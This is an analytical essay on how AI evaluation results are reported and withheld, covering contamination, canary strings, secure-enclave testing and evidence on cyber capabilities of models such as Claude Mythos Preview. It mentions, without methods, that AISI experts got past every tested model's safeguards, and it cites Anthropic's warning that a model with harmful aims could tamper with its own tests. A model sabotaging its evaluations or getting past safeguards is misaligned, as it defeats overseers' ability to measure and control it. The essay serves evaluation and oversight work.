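Changes in test setup also distort comparisons between models. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* describes how OpenAI scored o1 on AIME, a mathematics test, by taking the most common answer from 64 attempts. OpenAI used 8 attempts for o3, and for GPT-5 it seems to have stopped taking the most common answer and added tools. Part of any difference between these scores may come from the change in method. OpenAI handled this problem better in September 2026, when it changed some of its alignment tests after releasing GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI (2026) noted the change in the system card and added Astra's results on the new versions, which gives readers a baseline for comparing later models.

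A report that compares a model with "experts" may also not say how they were chosen. McCaslin and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a panel of 15 biologists with an average score of 62%. The microbiologists on the panel average 71% on questions in their own speciality but 58% on other questions. A developer could truthfully write that a model that scored 65% "outperforms experts", even though it would do worse than the specialists an attacker would most want to replace. The claim would be weaker still if the experts had ten minutes per question and the model had an hour.

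An unreported run can greatly change what a reader would conclude. If a developer runs 20 tasks and the model solves 12, then runs 20 more and it solves 4, the combined rate is 40%, but a reader who sees only the first run would think it was 60%. Leaving out a success can be worse. If a model fails 20 times in the reported session but succeeded once in an earlier, unreported one, the developer knows it can do the task, while readers think it probably can't.

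A checklist cannot reveal a run that nobody mentions, but a developer could give its test plan to an outside body in advance so that somebody could later compare the plan with the published results.

### Two formats for any kind of evaluation

STREAM covers a narrow set of tests in depth. Two other projects with confusingly similar names propose formats for AI evaluations in general.

In *EvalCards*, Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose an evaluation summary of about one page, based on a review of 68 papers on evaluation reporting. The summary lists the languages and input types the developer tested, and identifies the test, scoring method and prompting method behind every score. It also has space for outside risk assessments. The researchers want developers to put the summary wherever people get the model, and to publish a procedure for disputing its claims, with deadlines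 for a reply.

The researchers filled in cards for three models from public documents and found information missing for each. The release post for one of Alibaba's small Qwen3 models advertised training in 119 languages, but the tests it cited covered 63. The researchers found no safety tests for that model. For OLMo 2, an open model, they found safety results only as one average over six tests, so a reader could not tell whether it did badly on, say, toxic language. Google mentioned a review of Gemini 2.0 Flash by its safety committee but gave no concrete findings.

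*Evaluation Cards* (Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) introduces a website that collects existing results instead of waiting for developers to fill in a form. By June 2026 it held about 102,000 results on 635 tests for 5,816 models. For each result, the site shows whether readers have the settings needed to repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether other reports of it agree. It also traces broad claims to their source. For example, it shows that GPT-5's reported score of 99.4% on "MATH" is its accuracy on the advanced part of a test called MATH-500. Readers can report errors, and the EvalEval Coalition, which runs the site, keeps a record of corrections.

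The collection shows that readers can seldom check a published score. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of results, most often the maximum answer length or the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. For 98.2% of model-test pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the site's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the threshold ignores sampling error, but someone reading a single report could not have seen them.

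Ghosh and colleagues also report that the typical test has only 10.7% of the documentation they look for. This low figure probably reflects gaps in their own collection as well as poor reporting. They had matched detailed background records to just 211 of the 635 tests, and they also count fields that the project added itself and that nobody has yet filled in.

EvalCards would help readers understand a single model, and Evaluation Cards help them compare many. Neither replaces STREAM for judgments about weapons, because a reader could know every setting of a test and still not know which threat it represents or what score should cause concern.

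### Can there be too much detail?

System cards are already longer than most people will read. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, written by someone who regularly reviews such documents, acknowledges skipping parts of a 319-page card. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of the next card, focuses on what had changed. A developer could put a worrying result on page 250 and truthfully claim to have disclosed it.

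Most of what Reed and colleagues found missing would take up little space. A developer would need less than a page per test to add a redacted question, the computing limit and the score that would have changed its conclusion. McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences are enough for many of their criteria, and they provide a three-page template. Developers could also make room by cutting material from their cards that has no bearing on their conclusions.

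Readers need different amounts of detail. The Evaluation Cards site opens with a plain summary and lets specialists switch to the technical settings. Where the technical view lists a missing prompt template, the summary says that nobody has documented how the model was prompted. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canadian government guidance from ISED, similarly recommends that evaluators clearly state a test's purpose and the uses it is meant to inform.

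A developer's summary can mislead because the developer chooses what to include. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra, a short numbered list that links to the full card, describes the model as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". Readers have to open the card to find out how OpenAI measured this and how large the difference is. Most won't, but they benefit if a few specialists do. For example, the objection about the $50 limit on Mythos 5.1 came from people who had read closely enough to find that figure in a card of more than 200 pages.

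There is still little evidence on which format people understand best. Ghosh and colleagues received mostly favourable comments in about a dozen interviews and plan a proper study of how people use the site. Dhar and colleagues suggest giving readers short and long versions of the same report and testing whether they can find the test conditions, recognise an unsupported claim and work out how to challenge it.

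## Why are results held back, and what can be shared anyway?

Developers and outside evaluators give several reasons for withholding test results. Publication could help an attacker, spoil a test for later use, reveal trade secrets, or invite lawsuits and bad press. Writing everything up also takes time that staff rarely have before a release. Each reason applies to only some parts of an evaluation. For example, the risk of helping an attacker may justify withholding a question about a pathogen, but it hardly justifies withholding the number of questions.

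### Results that could help an attacker

An information hazard is a harm that could follow from publishing true information. In biology, a test question or a model's answer might contain a step that an attacker is missing. Researchers also worry about attention hazards, where a publication alerts people that AI could help with a certain kind of attack, even though it doesn't teach them a technique.

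The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025) gives the large developers' view of what this should mean for biology tests. It sorts the information from an evaluation into three tiers:

| Tier | Who sees it | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | The research question, general methods, models tested, an example question, main findings, scores of human participants, limitations |
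| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, elicitation |
| 3 | Those who must act on it, such as the developer and sometimes national security agencies | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

The public tier is fairly broad and would include most of what STREAM calls for. The main conflict is over elicitation. The Forum notes that many experts wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation, but there was too little agreement to put these in the public tier. As a compromise, it suggests that developers might publish the hours they spent on elicitation, or general facts such as whether the model had tools.

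Researchers who publish tests in this field tend to redact a little and release the rest. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, leaves out one prompt, for a task called Screening Evasion. The researchers argue for publishing the rest because the tasks cover abilities already described in the scientific literature, and because major AI companies use the test before releasing models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) acknowledges that its main finding, that language models can raise people with little biology training to expert level, is an attention hazard. The researchers published it anyway because hiding it would obscure a fast-changing risk and slow work on safeguards.

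These are judgments about what attackers would do with the information, and they are hard to check because attackers don't report what they read. The case for withholding is strongest for a specific recipe or a working method of getting past a model's safeguards, because judging the harm doesn't require guessing how people will react to news. It is weaker for a finding such as "this model helps novices" when the model is public, since anyone can try it and find out.

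A developer can also keep its questions private and still publish scores. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) sorts its biology tests into public ones, private ones on abilities with both good and harmful uses, and private ones on work directly tied to dangerous agents. It reports on tests from these categories and notes that one model refused 3% to 4% of the questions on two of the tests, which helps a reader judge whether refusals lowered the score.

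Secrecy can also force developers to make decisions about catastrophic risk using threat models they don't trust. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it had only a limited understanding of who might attempt a biological attack and which abilities would help them, partly because of restrictions on access to information. It was therefore less sure than it wanted to be that the model fell below its threshold. Governments probably hold some of the missing information, and they may have good reasons to keep it secret.

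Delay can make sensitive details safer to publish. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing a vulnerability more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 after ten weeks, so customers would learn nothing about the model they were using from a report published a year late. Outsiders could still use the report to check whether the developer's judgment at the time had been sound.

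UK AISI both delays and aggregates its results. Its trends report pooled two years of results and was its first public analysis of trends in tests it had been running since November 2023. Pooled results show how fast the whole field is moving without exposing any one company's weaknesses, so they can't help a hospital choose between two models.

### Tests that leak into training data

Evaluators often keep their questions private to avoid contamination, because developers may collect any online test along with the rest of the web. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), a report on secure testing, cites a 2024 analysis by Xu and colleagues that found strong signs of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models.

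*Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much leaked test problems raise a model's score. The researchers trained dozens of small models on web text mixed with between zero and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems. Up to ten copies made little difference to the scores, while around 100 copies raised them sharply. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, because the models had memorised the text without learning any mathematics.

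It is hard to say what this implies for frontier models, which are much larger than the largest model in the experiment (344 million weights) and are trained on far more text. In the experiment, larger models gained more from the same number of copies, but training on more fresh text diluted the effect.

Contamination can make a model look more dangerous than it is, for example when the model has memorised the answers to a hacking test. That could lead to needless restrictions but not to a missed threat. The case for secrecy is stronger for tests of safeguards, because a model that has learned to refuse the exact prompts in such a test looks safer than it is. For both kinds of test, the case applies to the questions and the transcripts that contain them, but not to the method or the score.

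Evaluators who publish their questions often add a canary string, a unique run of characters that marks a document as test material. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove every document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, pioneered this in 2022, and many later tests reused its string so that existing filters would catch them too.

*reasons to care about canary strings*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives reasons to doubt that the method has worked. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet could reproduce canary strings, and so could Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. This shows that documents containing the strings got into the training data, but it doesn't prove that the models trained on the tests, because blog posts about evaluation also contain the strings.

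Google deliberately doesn't filter by canary and instead looks for the text of known test questions. In the comments on the post, someone with direct knowledge of Gemini defended this as the stronger method because it also catches copies with the canary removed, though they would prefer to use both. Using both seems right, since a canary can reveal a test the developer has never heard of, which a search for known questions would miss.

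Canaries also rely on developers' goodwill, since they don't stop a developer that wants to train on the test, as *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out. Neither method reliably catches reworded questions, the "semantic duplicates" that *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) examines, because a paraphrase can lose both the canary and the original wording.

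A canary string can also help detect leaks. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, attaches one to every item in its private portion, so if a model reproduces the string, the private items may have leaked. However, the researchers put the same string in their public repository, where a model could have picked it up. Reproducing the string is therefore evidence of a leak only if the developer never had access to that repository, which is hard to establish for anything on the open web. A second string, used only in the private portion, would avoid this problem.

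Splitting a test into public and private parts is more reliable, because the private part still works if a developer trains on the public one. This happened with ARC-AGI-1, a test of visual puzzles. In its card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic first stated that it had trained only on the puzzles published for training. In November 2025, it corrected the card to say it had also trained on the public test puzzles. The scores in the corrected card were still usable because they came from a semi-private set that Anthropic had not trained on.

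If the tester picks the published questions at random, outsiders can also use them to judge the quality of the whole test. Suppose 10% of a test's 200 questions are faulty, and the tester publishes 20 at random. There is about an 89% chance that the sample includes at least one faulty question, and the other 180 questions stay secret. A tester who selects the 20 by hand can leave out the faulty ones.

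### Trade secrets and double-blind tests

A model's weights are its developer's most valuable secret. According to *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025), the most advanced models at the time cost tens of millions of dollars to train, so anyone who stole the weights would get the benefit of that spending for free. National security and the danger of misuse are further reasons to guard them. Developers can also plausibly claim trade secrecy for training data, the software that runs the model and some elicitation methods, but not for the number of tasks in a test or the score of a human baseline.

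Evaluators, like developers, have confidential information to protect, and an ordinary test puts one side's at risk. The developer could read the test questions if the evaluator sends them to the developer's servers, while handing over the model weights instead would mean the evaluator could leak them. Contracts and promises not to keep records reduce both risks but depend on trust.

A secure enclave is a technical way to run a test while keeping the model and the questions private. It is a protected part of a computer, designed so that even the computer's owner cannot read its contents. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory. It also calculates a hash of the enclave's software, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint, and signs it with a key derived from secret numbers that the manufacturer built into the chip. Both parties check that the signed hash matches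 the one expected for the software they agreed on. If it does, one sends in the model and the other sends in the questions. The enclave runs the test, releases the results and then shuts down.

The non-profit OpenMined tried this in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that the trial used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset as harmless stand-ins. The process took 28 minutes. The data transfer and the test itself took just over one minute, and people spent most of the rest agreeing on and approving what the enclave would run.

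In August 2026, Google DeepMind announced the first double-blind tests with real secrets on both sides, run on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the non-profit AVERI used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, while Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. Neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google was not supposed to be able to see the prompts or the answers.

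That last protection was weaker than the name "double-blind" suggests. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer don't conspire against them, and here the cloud provider was Google, which also owned the model. Trask and colleagues, about half of whom work at Google, list further gaps. Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. AVERI couldn't inspect all of the model's software because some of it was proprietary, though AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Outsiders couldn't rebuild part of the operating system to check that it matched the published code.

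An evaluator that didn't trust Google at all would therefore not have been fully protected, though Google would have had to make a deliberate effort to see the prompts. The setup should still prevent the accidental leaks that probably cause much contamination. Running the enclave with a rival cloud provider would remove the most obvious conflict of interest. NIST is also working with OpenMined on private evaluations, which may lead to standards that neither the developer nor the evaluator wrote.

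The technique also has to work on much larger models. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single graphics chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The most powerful models need several terabytes, which usually makes current enclaves impractical, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a summary of a May meeting on ways to verify claims about AI. A confidential test also informs the public only if somebody publishes the results. The technical report on the Google pilots explains the method at length but gives no scores.

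### Fixing a result before revealing it

Hashes have a simpler use, called a cryptographic commitment, that needs no special hardware. A developer that wants to prove it chose its danger threshold before testing can write the threshold in a document and publish only the document's hash. Nobody can work back from the hash to the document. When the developer later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash, which won't match if even one character has changed.

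The developer has to add a long random number to the document before hashing it. If the document held only a whole-number percentage, there would be just 101 possibilities, and a reader could hash each one and see which matched.

STREAM suggests filing such conditions in advance with an outside body, which a commitment could replace. A developer could also commit to a test plan, a set of private questions, or a result that it wants to reveal only after repairing a flaw. However, a commitment proves only that the developer had written the document by a certain time, and the document could be false. The developer could also commit to five different thresholds and later reveal only the one that suits it, or reveal nothing. A public register of numbered commitments, each with a date by which the developer must open it, would expose both tricks because readers would see which entries stayed closed.

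A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing that a statement about hidden data is true. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used one to prove that a model with fixed, secret weights reached a stated score on a public test. A reader can check the proof without seeing the weights or rerunning the test. *ZK-SR117* (2026), a design for checking banks for unfair lending, has the bank first commit to its data and then prove facts about that data. It describes enclaves as industry's usual alternative, in which an examiner trusts the chip manufacturer instead of a mathematical proof.

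The obstacle is the amount of computation required. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) calls such proofs computationally prohibitive for models with tens of billions of parameters. Participants at the May workshop were more hopeful. Producing a proof has historically taken many orders of magnitude longer than running the model, but researchers have narrowed the gap in the past two years. Real-time proofs for frontier models now look plausible within some years.

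An option that takes fewer resources is to record a model's inputs and outputs, then rerun a sample later and check for differences. Even an honest rerun can differ slightly because computers round numbers, so the order in which they add them affects the result. One team at the workshop presented a prototype that accounts for these differences.

These methods would be most useful for checking whether the model on sale is the one the evaluators tested. Anthropic has committed to building a prototype that ties a model's outputs to a specific set of weights. But even a perfect proof of a score does not show whether the test was good or whether the testers ran other tests without reporting them.

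### Liability, reputation and confidential exchange

Developers cite legal and commercial risk as reasons for secrecy, but rarely embarrassment. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The court order against Capital One shows that the legal fear has some basis. This fear applies most to transcripts, internal discussions and specific flaws, which a lawyer could use to argue that the company knew of a danger.

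In March 2025 the Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share three kinds of information confidentially: weaknesses in models (including ways to get past their safeguards), threats such as attempts to steal or manipulate a model, and dangerous capabilities. By May 2026 the participants were Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Recipients may use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards, designing evaluations or preparing for incidents.

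Sharing privately among developers suits information that they can act on and the public can't. If a trick defeats the safeguards of one company's model, the others can test and fix their own models before anyone publishes the trick. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged collections of such tricks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the exchange to develop test datasets for prompts that could serve good or harmful purposes.

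The Forum says the exchange has led to concrete improvements at member companies but doesn't identify any, so outsiders can't verify the benefits. A forum comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, points out that the full agreement isn't public, so nobody outside can tell how the Forum enforces it, if at all. xAI and the Chinese developers don't participate, although an attacker can use their models too. The Forum says it plans to try sharing with non-member companies.

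The same comment suggests that a company's lawyers and press officers may approve sharing safety research with rivals more readily than publishing it, because sharing is less likely to cause bad publicity. This helps companies learn from each other's research, but it could also mean that findings are never published, including embarrassing ones that customers would often want to know about.

The Forum also recommends that taking part in an exchange should not trigger a duty to report to regulators, since companies would otherwise share less. This is reasonable for early warnings and minor flaws, but it would be harmful if companies came to treat telling each other as a substitute for telling the government. The simplest safeguard is to base the duty on what happened, as the state laws do, so that companies must report a serious incident whether or not they have also told their rivals.

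### Cost and release deadlines

Testing already strains developers' schedules. In the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had relied heavily on the model to debug the software used to test it and to analyse the results. A model with harmful aims could have tampered with its own tests. Anthropic found no sign of such aims and didn't think the risk was significant, but it warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

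Staff in that position can't be expected to redact thousands of transcripts before release day. But this is a weaker argument for withholding results after release, because a developer can publish a short report at launch and add to it later, as OpenAI did with its GPT-6 Astra card. If the developer promises a date for the longer report, readers can notice if it never arrives.

Cost can't explain why testers leave out details they already had. Ghosh and colleagues compared developers' and outsiders' results for the same models and tests, and found that outsiders had reported basic settings, such as the temperature, in 16.6% of cases and developers in none. The testers had to choose these settings to run the test, and could have published them in one line.

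### Why silence persists

Developers even leave out information that their own industry body considers safe to publish. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum recommended that reports on biology tests include one example question, with any hazardous details removed. Over the next three months, Forum members published the three cards that Reed and colleagues audited, and none included an example question.

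In 1981, two economists argued that buyers should treat a seller's silence as bad news, so sellers shouldn't hold back what they know about their products. Sanford Grossman made the argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Paul Milgrom made it in *Good News and Bad News*. Both assumed that the seller knows how good the product is, can prove it for free and can't get away with lying, and that buyers know all this.

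Suppose companies have safety ratings from 1 (worst) to 10, all equally common, and each can publish its rating or say nothing. If every company says nothing, readers assume the average, 5.5. Companies rated 6 or more can improve on that by publishing, so they do. Readers now know that the silent companies are rated 1 to 5, and assume a 3. This gives companies rated 4 and 5 a reason to publish, which lowers the average of the rest to 2. The process continues until only the companies rated 1 have nothing to gain by publishing, and readers can infer their rating from their silence.

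Robert Verrecchia showed in *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) that the process stops early if disclosing hurts the company. Suppose publishing does as much harm as losing two points from its rating, because it reveals secrets or takes up staff time. Once only companies rated 1 to 5 are silent, readers assume a silent company is a 3. A company rated 5 would also end up with a 3 if it published, after losing the two points, so it may as well stay silent, and readers can no longer tell it from a company rated 1.

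The process also fails if readers don't know whether the company has anything to disclose, as Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985). A company with a bad result can then stay silent, and readers can't distinguish it from one that never ran the test. This fits AI evaluation well, since few outsiders can find out which tests a developer has run.

An invented example shows how much a reader can infer when a test result isn't published. Suppose developers run 100 tests, and 20 give alarming results. They publish 40% of the alarming results and 80% of the reassuring ones.

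| | Published | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Reassuring | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Total | 72 | 28 | 100 |

Of the 28 withheld results, 12 are alarming. If a reader knows that a developer ran a test and didn't publish the result, the chance that the result was alarming therefore rises from 20% to about 43%. It is still more likely to have been reassuring, so withholding a result is a reason to ask questions but doesn't prove a cover-up. Only 8 of the 72 published results, or 11%, are alarming, so a reader who counts only those would think that alarming results are about half as common as they are.

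Suppose there are also 100 models that nobody tested, 20 of which would have given alarming results. A reader who can't tell a withheld result from a missing test now sees 128 models with no published result, of which 32, or 25%, are dangerous. That is only 5 percentage points above the 20% the reader started with, so uncertainty about whether a test took place has removed most of the penalty for hiding a bad result.

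What a reader can infer from silence depends on how often developers publish alarming results and how often they publish other results, and both rates are unknown. If 20% of results were alarming and developers published 80% of each kind, an unpublished result would be no more likely to be alarming than a published one, and the published results would reflect the true rate. If developers withheld every alarming result but still published 80% of the others, an unpublished result would have a 56% chance of being alarming.

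This creates a problem for the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, some of which depend on the result. For example, the Forum advises against naming the model in a report if the test reveals a weakness that could greatly increase biological risk, unless the model is already public. If a company usually names its models and omits the name only when the finding is serious, anyone, including an attacker, can infer from a missing name that the finding is serious. The company would protect the secret better if it decided what to withhold before seeing the result and applied the same rule every time.

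The Forum recommends that companies publish an overall level of risk even when they keep the details private, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.2's hacking ability. With very little effort, developers could also publish a list of every dangerous-capability test they ran on a model, including those whose results they withhold. The names of most tests reveal nothing useful to an attacker. In the invented example, readers could use such a list to distinguish the 28 withheld results from the 100 missing tests, and the chance that a withheld result was alarming would rise back from 25% to 43%. Developers with good results would then have a stronger reason to publish them.

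## What do published results show about threats, and what do the gaps leave unclear?

To judge how dangerous a model is from published results, a reader has to work out which part of an attack each result covers. A gang that wants to extort money from a company, for example, has to find a weakness in the company's software, turn it into a working attack, spread through the network, avoid detection and get paid. For each step, the reader can ask whether anyone has tested AI on it, and how the model did compared with the people or tools the gang could already use. The reader can then ask what would still stop the gang if AI did that step perfectly.

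One hard step can limit the chance that a whole attack succeeds. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of writing a workable plan and, with such a plan, a 5% chance of carrying it out. The chance of doing both is 1%. A model that raises the first figure to 80% raises the total to 4%, which is a serious increase, but no further improvement in planning can take the total above 5%. Someone who has seen only a test of planning doesn't know whether that limit is 5% or 50%.

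### What UK AISI had tested by the end of 2025

UK AISI published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025, after testing more than 30 models released between 2022 and October 2025. Until then, it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

AISI usually ran each task ten times per model. Its charts show the best score any model had reached so far, so the line can never fall, and readers can't tell from it whether a typical model is close behind. AISI warns readers not to use the charts to compare models or developers. It also withheld the details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse. This is reasonable, but readers often learn only that models improved at "biology" or "cyber", not which step of an attack has become easier.

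In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete any of its expert-level hacking tasks, which normally require more than ten years of experience. It estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. Models were much weaker on cyber ranges, which are practice networks where an attack takes many steps. AISI reported results for the first three of nine stages in one range, and models increasingly completed the easiest of these but seldom the other two.

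Anyone who wants to misuse a commercial model also has to get past its safeguards. AISI's experts did so with every system they tested. For requests about biological misuse, it took them 10 minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer. It found that safeguards had improved much less outside biology and in models with open weights, where users can remove them.

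The hacking figures were soon out of date. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a doubling time of 4.7 months and reported that two new models, including Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, had exceeded even that trend.

### Claude Mythos Preview: exploiting flaws and finding them

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and at first gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could secure important software before attackers had similar tools. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published the same day, reported that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Exploiting a flaw means turning it into a working attack. An attacker needs to do both, but a model can be much better at one than the other.

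Anthropic tested two of its models on turning a set of flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits. The earlier model, Opus 4.6, succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times.

The evidence on finding flaws was harder to check. Anthropic said it had identified thousands of severe flaws, but it could describe very few because more than 99% of them were still unfixed. For some of the others, it published hashes of documents it promised to release within 135 days of reporting each flaw. Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that the missing details made some of their claims difficult to verify.

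A hash can't show that a flaw is serious, so Anthropic also hired security professionals to review the model's reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of 198 cases. Anthropic calculated that if the same rate held for the remaining reports, the model had found more than a thousand other critical flaws. But Anthropic sends the most severe findings to human reviewers first, so the 198 cases may not be typical.

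Some outsiders were unconvinced. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes a sceptic who complained that nobody else could evaluate the model, and that the test conditions and the human role were unclear. Carlini and colleagues did say that the model had found almost all the flaws without human help after an initial prompt, but readers could not check this. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin described himself as "50/50" on the question.

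UK AISI was one of the few outside bodies that could test Claude Mythos Preview. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a 73% success rate on expert-level tasks. Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say how it would do against a well-defended company.

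The leap looked smaller after AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives its score on expert-level tasks as 71.4%, and Mythos Preview's as 68.6% instead of the earlier 73%. The Decoder pointed out that the gap was within the margin of error. People who had doubted Anthropic could argue that a rival had matched its model and that no catastrophe had followed.

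Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, explains much of this disagreement. It combines about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure exploitation, into a single scale. On this scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months), while GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

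Part of the confusion arose because many of the tests that people had used to compare the two models were too easy. When both models score close to the maximum, the better one has no room to show it. There were also two versions of Mythos Preview. The early one was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.5, while the one that Anthropic's partners received was much stronger. Some of the people arguing about "Mythos Preview" were therefore describing different models, and both sides could have been right. AISI later tested a newer version, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, which the first had failed. (Ten attempts are too few to show that the rise from 3 to 6 was more than luck.)

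Harder tests from universities strengthened the case. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports results on ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. Mythos Preview gained the highest level of control with 21 of them. No other model did so under the same conditions, although one managed it with two flaws when using its own special software. On ExploitGym, a set of 898 flaws in widely used programs, Mythos Preview succeeded with 157, compared with 15 for Opus 4.6. Anthropic ran these trials of its models itself, but it gave the ExploitBench transcripts to the academics who had built the test, and they verified the results without needing access to the model.

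### Which data would have settled the second question

Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's jump in exploiting flaws was real, but could not tell how much better the model was at finding them. Across 21 organisations, the number of severe flaws made public was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But this rise doesn't isolate the model's skill, because partners were also searching much harder than before after Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use.

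Suppose an older model finds 10 flaws for every $10,000 spent and a newer one finds 12. A company that switched to the newer model and tripled its spending from $10,000 to $30,000 would find 36 flaws instead of 10. That 260% rise is almost exactly the rise in May, even though the newer model is only 20% better.

Reports from people who used the model are also inconclusive. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, considered it as good as elite security researchers. In curl, a widely used program for transferring data, it found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the project's lead saw no sign that it did better than earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that earlier AI tools were already very good, but people and machines had checked curl so often that little may have been left for any model to find. The security start-up AISLE claimed that small open models could recognise several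 of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in a large program.

Answering the question would require giving older and newer models the same programs and budget, then counting the real flaws they found, the false alarms and the hours people spent checking. In June, no public test of finding flaws in source code was hard enough for the best models.

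Anthropic ran its models once on each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs and recorded the crashes they caused. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes of the two mildest kinds, compared with roughly 250 to 275 for Opus 4.6. This suggests that Mythos Preview was about twice as good at causing such crashes, but a newer model may cost more per run, so the two may not have had equal budgets. Outsiders can't repeat the test because it is private. Anthropic later published another result from the same collection of programs, in which Mythos Preview caused a crash 76.7% of the time and Opus 4.8 did so 61.5% of the time. That must be a different measure, because 595 out of 7,000 is less than 9%, so readers can't combine the two results.

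Anthropic had a good reason to withhold the flaws, but that reason did not apply to the missing figures, because an attacker would learn nothing useful from what each partner had spent or how many flaws an older model found on the same budget. Anthropic did publish some costs, including less than $20,000 for a thousand runs on the operating system OpenBSD, which found several dozen flaws. The same figures for Opus 4.6 would have let readers compare the two models.

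Epoch AI tentatively thinks that much of the improvement in finding flaws may consist of fewer false alarms and better judgments of severity. That would still help defenders a great deal, because people have to check each report before anyone fixes the flaw.

### Harder targets since the summer

In April, AISI could not say how a model would do against a better-protected network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, gives a partial answer. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models took control of their target in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. A typical run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026).

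AISI published a long list of caveats with this result. It had disabled the models' safeguards. The network ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them, and one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small, with no real users or cloud services. A configuration mistake had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

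The mistake made it easier for the models to get into the network, so the test is better evidence of what they can do once inside than of whether they can break in. The test had no human defenders, so it can't show whether a security team would have stopped the models. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, who may have less skill than the model but know the target better.

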